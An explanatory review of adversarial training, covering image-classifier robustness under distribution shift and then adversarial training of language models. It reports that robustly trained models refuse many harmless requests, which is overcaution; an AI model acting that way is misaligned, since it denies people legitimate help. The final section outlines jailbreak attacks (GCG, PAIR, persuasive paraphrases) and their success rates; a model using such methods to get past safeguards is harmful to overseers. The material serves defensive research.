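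Part of the problem with contrast may simply be that the corruption shrinks useful differences to a size the network was trained to ignore. If a corruption reduces contrast to a tenth, a difference of 80/255 between an object and its background shrinks to 8/255, and a network trained to ignore changes of 8/255 may ignore the object too. Yi and colleagues similarly suggest that fog, brightness and contrast corruptions change the scale of the adversarial perturbation.

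### A guarantee for nearby data

Yi and colleagues also proved a theorem that connects resistance to perturbations with accuracy on new data. They measure the distance between two distributions of images by how much the images would have to change to turn one distribution into the other. In the ℓ∞ version, no pixel value can change by more than r.

Suppose that changes of up to 2r raise or lower a model's loss on the training images by at most ε on average. Then, with high probability, for every new distribution within distance r:

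loss on new data ≤ loss on training data + ε + sampling error

The argument is that every new image lies close to the kind of image the model trained on, and the model's loss changes little over short distances. Adversarial training reduces this change, ε, so it should improve the worst case over all nearby distributions.

The theorem gives a reason to expect some benefit, but its sampling error is too large to give a usable guarantee for real photographs. The error includes the square root of (2d)^(2D/r² + 1) / n, where d is the number of input values, n is the number of training images and D is the largest ℓ1 distance between two possible images. On CIFAR-10, d is 3,072, and D is close to 3,072 if the images range from nearly black to nearly white. Even with a very generous r of 0.5, the exponent is about 24,600, while n is only 50,000.

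It also doesn't cover distant shifts. The researchers' example is ImageNet-R, a collection of cartoons and other renditions of ImageNet objects, where most pixels differ greatly from those in a photograph.

### Photographs, drawings and recordings from new sources

Corruptions are convenient because researchers can apply them to any image, but they may be a poor guide to changes that occur naturally. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) compared many ImageNet models on both kinds of shift. Robustness to artificial changes predicted robustness to natural ones weakly at best. Methods designed to improve robustness often did not help with the natural shifts, and training on more diverse data was the only approach that helped with several of them.

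Wang, Wang and colleagues found almost no difference in average accuracy between adversarial and ordinary training when models were tested on images from a new source. Their paper, *Improving Out-of-Distribution Generalization by Adversarial Training with Structured Priors* (2022), used DomainBed, a standard set of tests in which a model trains on images from several sources and is tested on another. For example, a model might train on photographs, paintings and cartoons and be tested on sketches. Average accuracy over five datasets was 63.7% with adversarial training and 63.9% with ordinary training. The differences were larger on some individual datasets, with adversarial training gaining 1.8 points on VLCS and losing 3.5 on NICO.

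The researchers argue that the usual perturbations have the wrong structure. Adversarial training computes a separate change for each image, whereas a change of source tends to affect many images in a similar way, for instance by putting the animals on snow instead of grass. They therefore tested two alternatives:

- One method learns up to 20 perturbations for each source and applies the same weighted mixture of them to all of its images.
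- The other learns one perturbation per source and forces it to have a simple, repetitive pattern. It does this by building each colour channel as the product of two narrow matrices, which can hold far fewer independent values than a full image.

These two methods averaged 72.2% and 69.1% accuracy, but nearly all of the improvement came from Colored MNIST, an artificial dataset in which a digit's colour is correlated with its label and that correlation changes between training and testing. Accuracy on Colored MNIST rose from 28.1% with ordinary training to 65.4% and 52.5%. On the other four datasets, the two methods averaged 73.9% and 73.3%, compared with 72.9% for ordinary training.

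Even the Colored MNIST result warrants some caution. The researchers chose the settings for that dataset using images from the test source, which a developer wouldn't have, and the first method's accuracy varied by about eight points between runs. But ordinary adversarial training reached only 29.1% accuracy under the same conditions, so the structure of the perturbations evidently mattered.

Adversarial training gives text classifiers small gains. Yi and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language model, while perturbing the lists of numbers that represent its input words. A model trained on short film reviews classified the sentiment of long ones with 91.5% accuracy, compared with 90.1% after ordinary training. A model trained on telephone conversations and tested on face-to-face ones judged whether one sentence follows from another with 83.6% accuracy, up from 81.6% with ordinary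 training. But among models trained to rate the similarity of video captions and tested on image captions, the adversarially trained ones did slightly worse.

#### Bird recordings

The best evidence that adversarial training helps under a natural shift comes from bird sound classification. In *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification*, Heinrich, Rauch and colleagues (2025) trained networks to identify bird species from recordings that mostly feature one clearly heard bird. They then tested the networks on recordings from fixed microphones in the field, where species overlap and there is background noise. The networks process each recording as a spectrogram, an image of how much energy the sound has at each pitch over time, and the attack altered this image.

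Across seven field datasets, adversarial training raised the mean average precision of one network design from 0.38 to 0.41 and of another from 0.38 to 0.42. This measure averages, over species, how well a network ranks recordings that contain the species above those that don't, and a perfect ranking scores 1. On a particularly noisy dataset with many overlapping calls, the second design improved from 0.25 to 0.32. Neither design gained more than 0.01 on the dataset where the score with ordinary training was already 0.68.

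The gains tended to be larger where the field recordings differed more from the training recordings. The rank correlation was 0.43 for the standard attack and 0.75 for an attack designed to change the network's internal representation. With only seven datasets, either correlation could be due to chance.

It is also unclear how much of the benefit came from perturbing the spectrograms, because the training method, a variant of TRADES, also perturbed the network's parameters, and the ordinary networks had neither treatment. But the researchers chose the perturbation limit on an eighth dataset, so they didn't tune it to the seven tests.

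### Robust networks as a starting point for other tasks

A developer who has some labelled data from the new source can use transfer learning, which means adapting a network trained on a large collection, such as ImageNet, to a new task. In *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) compared ordinary and adversarially trained ImageNet networks as starting points for 12 image classification tasks.

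In the simplest form of transfer, the network stays fixed and the developer trains only a linear classifier on its final representation. The robust networks did better on all 12 tasks, though by negligible amounts on a few, and their accuracy averaged 73.6%, compared with 68.5%. More than half of the total gain came from CIFAR-10, where accuracy rose from 81.3% to 95.5%, and CIFAR-100, where it rose from 60.1% to 81.2%. The gain on the other ten tasks averaged under three percentage points.

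When the researchers retrained the whole network on the new task, the difference almost disappeared, with average accuracies of 87.3% and 86.6%. Yi and colleagues found a similarly small effect on corrupted images. Adversarial pretraining on ImageNet, followed by ordinary training on CIFAR-10, gave about 70.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, one percentage point more than ordinary pretraining.

These results are surprising because the robust networks were less accurate on ImageNet itself, and networks that are more accurate on ImageNet usually transfer better. Salman and colleagues found that this was still true among networks with the same level of robustness. Robustness and accuracy seem to improve transfer separately, so a network that gains robustness can transfer better despite losing some accuracy.

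The best perturbation limit was an ℓ2 length of 3 for CIFAR-10 and 1 for CIFAR-100, but about a tenth as large for most of the other datasets. Image resolution may explain the difference. Enlarging a 32×32 image to ImageNet size turns each pixel into a block, so the new task doesn't depend on fine detail that a robust network would ignore. When the researchers shrank the images from every dataset to 32×32 and enlarged them again, the other datasets behaved much like CIFAR.

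### When a misleading cue stops working

Some shifts leave individual images looking normal but change which features tend to occur together. In Waterbirds, a standard test, a model has to tell water birds from land birds. The background matches the bird in most training photographs, so a model can do well by recognising water, but it then fails on a duck in a forest. The background is called a spurious feature because it is correlated with the label in training but doesn't determine it. The bird is the core feature.

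*Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022) showed that adversarial training can make a model rely more on spurious features. In its analysis of linear regression on artificial data with separate core and spurious features, training on ℓ1 or ℓ2 perturbations increased this reliance. Training on ℓ∞ perturbations did so only when the spurious features had a larger scale than the core ones. Relying on spurious features reduces accuracy when their correlation with the label changes, but can improve resistance to attack if the correlation persists. A developer who tests robustness only on data like the training data could therefore mistake greater reliance on spurious features for progress.

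#### How much the cue matters

*On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (Wang, Pan and Wang, 2026) uses two quantities to work out more precisely when this harm occurs.

The strength of the spurious correlation, ζ, is the share of training examples in which the spurious feature agrees with the label. At ζ = 0.5 the feature carries no information about the label, and at ζ = 1 it always agrees with the label.

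Each feature follows a bell curve around one of two centres, which are equally far from zero on opposite sides. Feature separability, m, measures how easy it is to tell which centre a value came from. For a single-number feature, m is the square of the distance, in standard deviations, from zero to a centre. For a feature made of several numbers, m = μᵀΣ⁻¹μ, where μ is the centre and Σ the covariance. The core feature has separability m₁ and the spurious feature m₂.

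A linear classifier combines the two features, with a relative weight τ on the spurious one. On this scale, τ = 0 ignores the spurious feature, and τ = 1 would be best if it always agreed with the label. The classifier's accuracy is:

accuracy = Φ( (m₁ ± τm₂) / √(m₁ + τ²m₂) )

Φ(x) is the fraction of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. The plus sign applies to the majority group, where the spurious feature agrees with the label, and the minus sign to the minority group, where it disagrees.

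Take m₁ = 1 and m₂ = 4, so the background is easier to read than the bird. With τ = 0.5, the calculation is:

- Majority: (1 + 2) / √2 ≈ 2.12, an accuracy of about 98%.
- Minority: (1 − 2) / √2 ≈ −0.71, an accuracy of about 24%.

With τ = 0.1, it becomes:

- Majority: (1 + 0.4) / √1.04 ≈ 1.37, an accuracy of about 92%.
- Minority: (1 − 0.4) / √1.04 ≈ 0.59, an accuracy of about 72%.

If the test data contain equal numbers from both groups, the lower weight raises accuracy from about 61% to 82%. But training may still favour the higher weight. In this model, τ = 0.5 gives the best possible training accuracy when about 96% of the examples belong to the majority, because failures on the minority hardly affect the average.

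#### When perturbations raise or lower the weight

Adversarial training is difficult to analyse directly because the attack changes every time the model does, so Wang, Pan and Wang analyse a two-stage proxy instead. They train one classifier on clean data, use its gradients to perturb all the training data once, and train a second classifier on the result. They then ask whether the second classifier gives the spurious feature more weight than the first.

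A calculation with the same example shows why the answer varies. If each feature has a standard deviation of 1, the core feature averages 1 in the direction of the correct label. The spurious feature averages 2 in that direction for the majority and −2 for the minority. If 95% of examples belong to the majority, the spurious feature's overall average is 0.95 × 2 − 0.05 × 2 = 1.8.

An ℓ∞ attack with a limit of 0.1 pushes both features 0.1 away from the correct label. This lowers the core average from 1 to 0.9 (10%) and the spurious average from 1.8 to 1.7 (about 6%). The spurious feature becomes more useful relative to the core feature, so the second classifier gives it more weight.

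Suppose that only 60% of examples belong to the majority. The spurious average is then 0.4, and the same attack removes a quarter of it. The second classifier gives the feature less weight, and accuracy on balanced data improves.

Making the core feature easier to read than the spurious one has the same effect, even when the spurious correlation is strong. If the core feature averages 2 and the spurious feature has centres at 1 and −1, a 95% majority gives the spurious feature an average of 0.9. The attack then removes 5% of the core average and 11% of the spurious average.

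An ℓ2 attack is less favourable because it divides its budget in proportion to the first classifier's coefficients. In the example with a 60% majority, the core feature's coefficient is about 12 times as large as the spurious feature's, although the core feature's average is only two and a half times as large. Nearly all of the perturbation therefore falls on the core feature, and the second classifier relies more on the spurious one.

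These calculations agree with Wang, Pan and Wang's results over a wide range of values. Training with ℓ2 perturbations generally reduced accuracy on balanced data. Training with ℓ∞ perturbations reduced it when the correlation was strong and the spurious feature was easier to read, but could improve it when the correlation was moderate or the core feature was easier to read. Standard adversarial training, with a new attack at every step, produced the same pattern as the proxy.

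All of these experiments used linear classifiers on synthetic Gaussian data with two features. Nobody yet has a good way to measure the separability of "bird" and "background" in real photographs, so developers can't use the theory to predict whether adversarial training will help. The theory is consistent with the poor result of ordinary adversarial training on Colored MNIST, where colour is a strong cue and very easy to read.

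### Which shifts resemble the training perturbations?

Sensor noise, compression and many kinds of blur most resemble the perturbations used in training. They alter fine detail but leave broad shapes in place, so a model that has learned to ignore small changes in detail is often unaffected by them too. The resemblance doesn't have to be exact, since random noise much larger than the training perturbations may still do less damage.

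Adversarially trained networks rely more heavily on the broad pattern of an image, which fog and low contrast alter. A change from photographs to sketches alters most pixels by far more than the usual perturbation sets allow. A change in backgrounds may not resemble a perturbation at all, because each new photograph can look ordinary. For these shifts, more varied training data or perturbations shared across a whole source are more promising than a larger ε, which lowers clean accuracy and still produces the wrong kind of change.

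## Why does the protection generalise so narrowly?

Researchers have not settled on one explanation. The most direct is that networks rely on patterns that predict the label but are easy to disturb, and adversarial training discourages reliance only on the patterns that its own perturbation set can disturb. Other explanations include a shortage of training data, a conflict between robustness and accuracy, and the huge variety of meaningless images that a network confidently recognises, but these mainly explain why robustness is hard to achieve at all.

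### Too few training examples

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, proved that robust learning can need many more examples than ordinary learning. Their model has two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, with centres at θ and −θ. Each example is its class's centre plus independent Gaussian noise in each of d input values:

x = y·θ + σ·noise

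The centre θ has length √d, so its entries are typically about 1 in size, and σ is a small constant times d^(1/4). The learner doesn't know θ and has to work from n labelled examples. Leaving out constant factors, the theorems state:

- One example is enough to get at most 1% error on unaltered inputs.
- About ε²√d examples are enough to get at most 1% error under an ℓ∞ attack with limit ε, for limits up to 1/4.
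- With fewer than about ε²√d / log d examples, every learning algorithm has an expected error of nearly one half under attack, which is no better than always giving the same answer.

For a fixed ε, quadrupling the number of values in an input therefore roughly doubles the number of examples needed for robustness, while one example is still enough for ordinary accuracy.

A calculation shows why the extra examples help. Suppose d = 10,000, every entry of θ is 1 or −1, and σ = 5. A learner with one example can multiply it by its label and use the result as the weights of a linear classifier. Each weight combines a signal of size 1 with noise of typical size 5. On a new example from class +1, the signals match in all 10,000 entries and add 10,000 to the score. The noise mostly cancels, leaving a random error of about 2,600, so the classifier is almost always right.

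An attacker can lower that score by ε‖w‖₁, as with the "cat" classifier. The noise in the weights doesn't cancel here, because the attacker picks a direction for each weight separately. With ε = 0.5, the attack can remove about 20,000, twice the score. If the learner averages 25 examples instead, the noise in each weight falls from 5 to 1. The same attack then removes about 5,800, and the random error is about 700, so the classifier withstands nearly every attack.

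The lower bound applies to every learning method, not just averaging. After seeing the examples, the learner's best estimates of the two centres are z and −z, and the entries of z are small when the evidence is weak. If no entry exceeds ε in magnitude, the attacker can shift new examples of the first class by −z and those of the second by z. Given what the learner knows, both classes then have the same distribution around zero, so no rule can tell them apart.

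Experiments on images partly fit this account. On CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained network classified its training images almost perfectly even under attack, but was only 47% accurate on test images under attack. It was about 87% accurate on unaltered test images, so the attacks caused most of its errors. On SVHN, a collection of more than 600,000 photographs of house numbers, accuracy on unaltered images levelled off with far fewer training examples than accuracy under attack did. The gains from millions of generated images, described earlier, also fit this account.

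The amount of data needed for robustness also depends on the kind of data. Schmidt and colleagues analysed a data model in which every input value is exactly 1 or −1. A threshold at zero undoes any change smaller than 1, so a classifier with this threshold can become robust from a single example. MNIST digits are nearly black and white, and adding a thresholding layer greatly reduced the number of training images needed for robustness. Adding the layer made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

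The theorem explains only part of this narrow protection. It uses one perturbation set throughout, so it can explain why robustness does not carry over from training images to test images, but not why a model trained on ℓ∞ changes fails under warping. The lower bound also holds for one kind of dataset shift, where the class centres move by up to ε and nobody alters individual examples, because the attacker in the proof makes the same change to every example of a class. Schmidt and colleagues add that real images may be less noisy than the data in their model, and that a learner with the right prior knowledge could need less data.

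### Useful features that break easily

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that adversarial perturbations often change something that really does help to predict the label. A feature, in their terms, is any function f that turns an image into a number, such as a measure of how furry the object looks. With two classes labelled +1 and −1, and S as the perturbation set:

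- A feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is positive, so that it tends to agree with the label.
- It is robust if the average is still positive when an attacker picks the worst δ in S for each image.
- It is non-robust if it is useful on unaltered images but the attacker can cancel or reverse the agreement.

Ordinary training has no reason to prefer robust features, since it rewards anything that predicts the label. To test whether non-robust features are useful by themselves, the researchers built a training set that looks mislabelled:

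1. They trained an ordinary classifier.
2. For each training image they chose a new class, and made a small perturbation that led the classifier to predict that class. A picture of a dog might still look like a dog but get the answer "cat".
3. They labelled the altered image with the new class.
4. They trained a new network on these images alone, and tested it on unaltered test images with their correct labels.

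In one version the new class was random, and in another it followed a fixed rule, so that, for example, every dog became a cat. The table gives accuracy on the normal test images.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Reduced version of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, new labels by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

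Random guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The fixed-rule result is more surprising because the visible content of those images consistently points to the wrong answer. A network that had learned from the dog's shape would label dogs in the test set as cats. The trained network got 43.7% right, so it must have learned from the perturbations, and what it learned also holds for ordinary photographs.

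Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt each training image so that it mainly contained the features an adversarially trained network used. Ordinary training on these images, with no attacks, produced a network with some robustness.

#### The replies

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, pointed out that a perturbation could also carry faint traces of robust features, such as a slight tint. A linear classifier using only provably robust features reached 23.5% accuracy after training on the randomly relabelled CIFAR-10 images, so such traces may account for some of the 63.3% accuracy. With the fixed rule, the same test gave 6.8%, which is below chance, so the fixed-rule experiment is much better evidence for non-robust features.

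*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) showed that some perturbations contain nothing useful. Nakkiran searched for perturbations that would fool one network without fooling ten others. With an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, these fooled the target 98.6% of the time but a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for PGD perturbations. When he repeated the fixed-rule experiment with them, the new network learned the wrong labels and scored only 2.5% on the correct test labels, compared with 23.7% with PGD perturbations.

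Nakkiran also built a task without fragile features, in which a network tells nearly black images from nearly white ones. A simple classifier can withstand changes of 0.9 on a scale where black is −1 and white is 1. But when 10% of the training labels were wrong and a ResNet-18 was trained until it had memorised them, changes of 0.01 fooled it on almost every test image. The network was robust when training stopped after one epoch.

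In *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), the original team accepted that such defects can cause vulnerability, but claimed that repairing them would not be enough because attacks could still exploit useful features. Nakkiran's results are compatible with that claim and support the team's view that perturbations transfer between networks that have learned the same fragile features.

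*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) later challenged how useful the fragile features are. The study trained networks on rebuilt images with four methods, three of which learn without labels, and compared each method's accuracy with what it achieved on natural CIFAR-10 images. In the worst case, images built from robust features kept 79% of that accuracy and images built from non-robust features kept 31%. Non-robust features may thus be closer to shortcuts for labelled training than to general information about the objects. The study also weakens the reverse experiment. A network trained in the ordinary way on "robust" images was only about 12% accurate under AutoAttack with an ℓ∞ limit of 4/255, so removing fragile features from the data is far from enough to make a network robust.

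In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) instead place the cause inside the network. They attribute it to superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting their representations overlap. An attacker can nudge many unrelated features slightly, and the overlaps add up to a large change in one of them. In small artificial networks, increasing superposition generally made attacks more damaging, and adversarial training reduced superposition. In a ResNet-18, they could only test whether robustness affects superposition, and they had to measure superposition indirectly. Their account may also explain the mislabelled-image result, since the nudged features are useful ones.

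#### Why this predicts narrow protection

Whether a feature is robust depends on the perturbation set. A feature that survives every ℓ∞ change of 8/255 may fail when an attacker bends the image slightly, and training on ℓ∞ changes doesn't penalise the network for using it. Ilyas and colleagues proved something similar for a classifier separating two Gaussian classes. Training it against ℓ2 attacks made its measure of distance a blend of the natural variation in the data and the ℓ2 norm, and a larger ε gave the norm more weight. In effect, a developer who chooses a norm is assuming which differences matter.

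This explanation fits the finding that robustness carries over better to other norm-limited attacks than to warping or recolouring. However, the mislabelled-image experiment didn't test any unfamiliar kind of perturbation. It shows that networks use fragile features, but the claim that this makes the protection narrow is an inference.

### Does robustness have to cost accuracy?

If fragile features are useful, giving them up should reduce accuracy on unaltered images. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, built a dataset in which this is unavoidable. Tramèr and Boneh's example, described earlier, is a variant of it. One strong feature equals the label, +1 or −1, with probability p = 0.95 and has the opposite sign otherwise. Many weak features together predict the label more than 99% of the time, but an ℓ∞ attacker can reverse them while hardly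 changing the strong one. The theorem states that any classifier with an error rate of δ on unaltered data has a robust accuracy of at most:

p/(1 − p) · δ = 19δ

A classifier that is 99% accurate can therefore have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one that is 96% accurate can have at most 76%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature has 95% standard accuracy and 95% robust accuracy.

The factor of 19 comes from inputs where the two kinds of feature disagree. Suppose the strong feature is +1 and the weak features point to −1. Without an attacker, the label is nearly always −1 and the strong feature is wrong, which happens for 5% of the examples in that class. An attacker can make the same pattern from any +1 example whose strong feature is right, which is 95% of that class. The classifier has to give the same answer in both cases, so for each unattacked example it gets wrong, it can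 get at most 19 more attacked examples right.

More data can't remove this limit, because it applies even to a classifier built with exact knowledge of the distribution. On MNIST, Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training raised clean accuracy when there were few training images, but lowered it as the training set grew.

#### Whether real images are like this

*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) argues that accuracy and robustness are not inherently in conflict. It found that, in four image datasets, images from different classes were much farther apart than the usual perturbation limits. If that holds for all possible images of each class, a classifier that assigns every input to the nearest class could be both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust, because no perturbation within those limits could move an image closer to the wrong class. The construction by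 Tsipras and colleagues has no such gap, since the same input can belong to either class.

The measured distances show only that the collected images are far apart. The labelling study described earlier found that attacks of 8/255 sometimes change what people see in a small picture, so the classes probably aren't fully separated. An accurate, robust classifier may also exist without anyone being able to find it. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) proves that, for any size of training set, there are problems where this happens. In these problems, a perfectly robust classifier exists and a simple method learns to classify unaltered inputs perfectly, but every learning method averages less than 51% robust accuracy. The problems are artificial, and the theorem doesn't establish that photographs resemble them. But it does show that developers may face a trade-off in practice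 even if an accurate, robust classifier exists.

Part of the trade-off may also come from the network's design. Wang compared two kinds of final layer in ordinarily trained networks. The usual kind computes a weighted sum for each class, and the other measures the distance from the representation to a typical example of the class. Weighted sums responded more strongly to small differences, which helped the network separate similar classes but also made it easier to attack. Wang tested these networks with a single gradient-based attack, so gradient masking could account for some of the distance-based layer's advantage in robustness.

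*Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* (2026) similarly argues that methods that discourage reliance on the misleading cues discussed earlier often lower accuracy on data like the training data, even if they help elsewhere.

If robustness reduces accuracy, that would also help to explain why the protection is narrow. Training keeps any feature that lowers the loss, so it removes a useful feature only if the training attacks exploit it. Training against a wider set of perturbations could then remove more useful features.

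### The space of images a network recognises

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, looked beyond photographs to every image that a network would accept. For a class c, they define the network's perceptual manifold as the set of all possible images to which it gives that class with a probability above 0.9:

{ x in [0, 1]^D : p(c | x) > 0.9 }

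The input space for CIFAR-10 has 3,072 dimensions. The set of images that a classifier labels "cat" includes many cat photographs, but it may also include images that look like static to a person.

To sample this set, the researchers started from random noise and followed the gradient until the network was more than 90% confident. They then estimated how many dimensions the samples occupied, mainly with the participation ratio:

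(λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_D)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λ_D²)

Each λ is the variance of the samples in one of D perpendicular directions. If the variance is spread equally over three directions, the ratio is 3. If one direction has a variance of 98 and two others have 1 each, the ratio is about 1.04.

For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the result was about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions. Natural images of a class gave about 10, or about 20 when estimated from distances between neighbouring samples. An ordinary ImageNet network gave more than 130,000 of 150,528 dimensions, compared with about 20 for photographs. CLIP, a model that matches images to text, gave similarly high figures even for a prompt of random letters.

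Volume typically grows exponentially with dimension, so the network classifies vastly more images as cats than a person would. Salvatore and colleagues propose that this is why adversarial perturbations exist. If these images fill nearly all of image space, every picture of a dog is close to one of them.

#### A toy model and 18 networks

They illustrated the idea by replacing the set with an ellipsoid of d dimensions and calculating its average squared distance from a random point. Each dimension that the ellipsoid lacks adds 1/6 to the squared distance, which is about 500 for small d and falls to about 50 when the ellipsoid has all 3,072 dimensions. Within this toy model, higher dimension causes shorter distances. But changing every colour value by 8/255 gives a squared length of only about 3, far less than 50, so the model doesn't explain why such small attacks succeed.

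The evidence from real networks is correlational. Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks of varying robustness, those with higher robust accuracy had lower-dimensional sets, and lower-dimensional sets were farther from random noise. ImageNet networks showed the same trends.

Even the most robust CIFAR-10 networks had a participation ratio of about 250, which is far below 3,060 but about 25 times the ratio for natural images. Most samples from these networks still looked like noise. The few recognisable ones came from the classes with the fewest dimensions, such as a deer from a set with a ratio of 80. A network with 43% robust accuracy had ratios from 1,397 to 3,016, depending on the class, so a network can evidently gain considerable robustness while its sets remain very high-dimensional.

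Two features of the method make the correlations harder to interpret. First, the search begins with random noise, which has a participation ratio of nearly 3,072. If a network is so fragile that a tiny change makes it confident, its samples will be almost unchanged noise, and their participation ratio will be close to the maximum. The measured dimension and the distance from noise are therefore not independent evidence. Second, robust networks tend to be less confident, typically giving correct answers a probability of 60% to 70%, so the 0.9 threshold selects more extreme images for them than for ordinary networks.

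None of the 18 networks was trained specifically to reduce the dimension. A better test of causation would be to reduce it directly, without training on attacks, and measure whether robustness improved. Researchers could also try to improve robustness while holding the dimension fixed. If they succeeded, low dimension would be a side effect of robustness and not a requirement for it.

### How far the explanations are compatible

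Most of these explanations can be true together. A shortage of data and an unavoidable trade-off may account for different parts of the error. The scaling formula from Bartoldson and colleagues is consistent with this, since it has one term that shrinks with more training images and a constant that doesn't. But the constant could also reflect the training method or images whose content the attack has changed.

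The fragile-feature and high-dimension explanations are also compatible. An attack may move an image into the "cat" set by adding a pattern that real cats share, or by exploiting a quirk of one network, as Nakkiran's perturbations did. Salvatore and colleagues object that fragile features alone wouldn't explain why the whole set shrinks in robust networks. But a network that ignores faint patterns needs larger, more organised changes before it becomes confident, and this alone might shrink the set.

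The accounts differ more in their predictions about what would widen the protection. If too little data is the main problem, more training images should improve resistance to the same perturbations on new images, but not necessarily to other kinds. If fragile features are the main problem, developers need perturbation sets that disturb more of those features. If dimension is the main problem, any method that shrinks the set of accepted images enough should also protect against perturbations that never appeared in training. Salvatore and colleagues didn't test the last prediction, because they measured robust accuracy only under ℓ∞ attacks.

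## How is adversarial training applied to language models, and where does it fail?

Adversarial training makes language models much harder to attack with methods like those used in training, and gives some protection against other methods. But an attacker can express the same request in so many ways that training always leaves some out. Models trained to refuse harmful requests under attack also often start refusing harmless ones. AI companies also use adversarial training in products that read emails and web pages, where it seems to reduce usefulness less, but they still add other safeguards.

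### What changes with text

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, so an attacker can't change a token slightly in the way they can brighten a pixel by 1/255. The size of an edit is also a poor guide to its effect on meaning. Deleting "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning, whereas translation can preserve it while changing every word. Text therefore has no natural equivalent of the small ball of permitted changes around an image.

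Researchers have to define the perturbation set another way. One common choice is to let the attacker append a fixed number of tokens to a request. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and 20 extra tokens, this set has about 10⁹⁰ members, and PGD can't move through it in small steps. Another choice is the set of all paraphrases of the request, which nobody can list.

The goal also differs, because an image classifier should give the same label before and after a small change, while a language model should avoid harmful output whatever the prompt. In *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) therefore treat prompts as triggers for harmful replies rather than as inputs whose meaning has to stay the same.

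The attack usually aims at one particular harmful reply, h, and searches for a prompt x′ that makes h more probable. A typical training loss then has three parts:

−log p(r | x′) + log p(h | x′) + ordinary loss on harmless conversations

Here r is a refusal. The first part falls as the refusal becomes more likely, and the second falls as the harmful reply becomes less likely. Without the third part, a model could do well by refusing everything.

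### Training on attacks made of text

*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) compares 18 attacks on 33 language models and proposes an adversarial training method called R2D2. R2D2 trains the model against GCG, an attack that uses gradients to suggest replacement tokens for a string in the prompt, tries many of them, and keeps those that make a harmful reply more likely.

GCG took 20 minutes to produce one attack on a model with 7 billion parameters. At that speed, making eight new attacks for each of 500 updates would take about a week on eight processors. R2D2 took 16 hours because it reuses its attacks:

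1. Keep a pool of 180 attack prompts, each paired with a harmful reply.
2. For each update, draw eight prompts from the pool and improve each with five more GCG steps against the current model.
3. Update the model with a three-part loss like the one above.
4. After every 50 updates, restart a fifth of the pool so that the attacks stay varied.

GCG succeeded 5.9% of the time against the model trained with R2D2, compared with 31.8% and 30.2% against two versions of Llama 2, previously the most robust models. R2D2 improved resistance to every attack in the comparison, but it helped less against attacks unlike GCG, such as PAIR and TAP, in which a second language model repeatedly rewrites the request.

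*MixAT* (2025) later tested the R2D2 model on 40 harmful requests and found that its protection varied by attack. GCG never succeeded, but persuasive paraphrases worked for 65% of the requests and jailbreaks written by people worked for 45%.

### Training on changes to token embeddings

A language model begins by converting each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that it can process. Unlike the tokens, these numbers can change slightly. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, used this to bring back a norm limit and a PGD-like attack. Their method, CAT, adds a change δᵢ to the embedding of each token and repeats this step ten times:

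δ ← δ + α · sign(∇ log p(h | x + δ))

The ℓ2 length of each perturbation δᵢ is at most ε, which was set to between 5% and 10% of the average length of the model's embeddings.

One such attack takes 20 passes through the model, compared with 2,570 for R2D2. Xhonneux and colleagues calculated that a whole training run needs at least 299 times less computing than one with R2D2. The saving in money is smaller. *MixAT* estimates that training a 7-billion-parameter model costs about $20 with CAT and $192 with R2D2.

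The method's weakness is that almost none of the altered embeddings correspond to real text, while a real rewording usually changes the embeddings by far more than ε. Protection against these changes therefore has to carry over to attacks that a person could type, and it partly did. CAT made all the tested models more robust on average. Fine-tuning one of them without the embedding attack brought no gain, so the improvement came from training against the attack. But PAIR still succeeded often against two of the models.

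The size of the benefit is uncertain, because two tests of R2D2 and CAT disagree. Xhonneux and colleagues found that the PAIR attack succeeded for 40% of requests against an R2D2 model and 10% against a CAT model. *MixAT* reports almost the reverse, with 7.5% for R2D2 and 42.5% for CAT. Both tests used only 40 requests. PAIR also depends on a second language model and on prompt formatting, so differences in set-up may explain the conflict.

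Latent adversarial training and circuit breakers, two representation-level defences, act on activations deeper in the network instead.

### Combining the two

MixAT rewrites a harmful request using one of 40 persuasion strategies, then perturbs the rewrite's embeddings. The model is therefore trained on perturbations around many wordings of a request instead of just one. By default, half of the training batches start from rewritten requests and half from the originals.

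The table gives results for Zephyr-7B, an open model. "Any attack" is the share of the 40 requests for which at least one tested attack succeeded. The last column is the share of requests the model answered in XSTest, a set of 250 harmless requests designed to detect over-refusal.

| Training | Any attack | GCG | Persuasive paraphrases | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 85% | 87.5% | 98.8% |
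| R2D2 | 77.5% | 0% | 65% | 33.6% |
| CAT | 70% | 5% | 40% | 50.8% |
| Paraphrases only | 77.5% | 55% | 2.5% | 94.0% |
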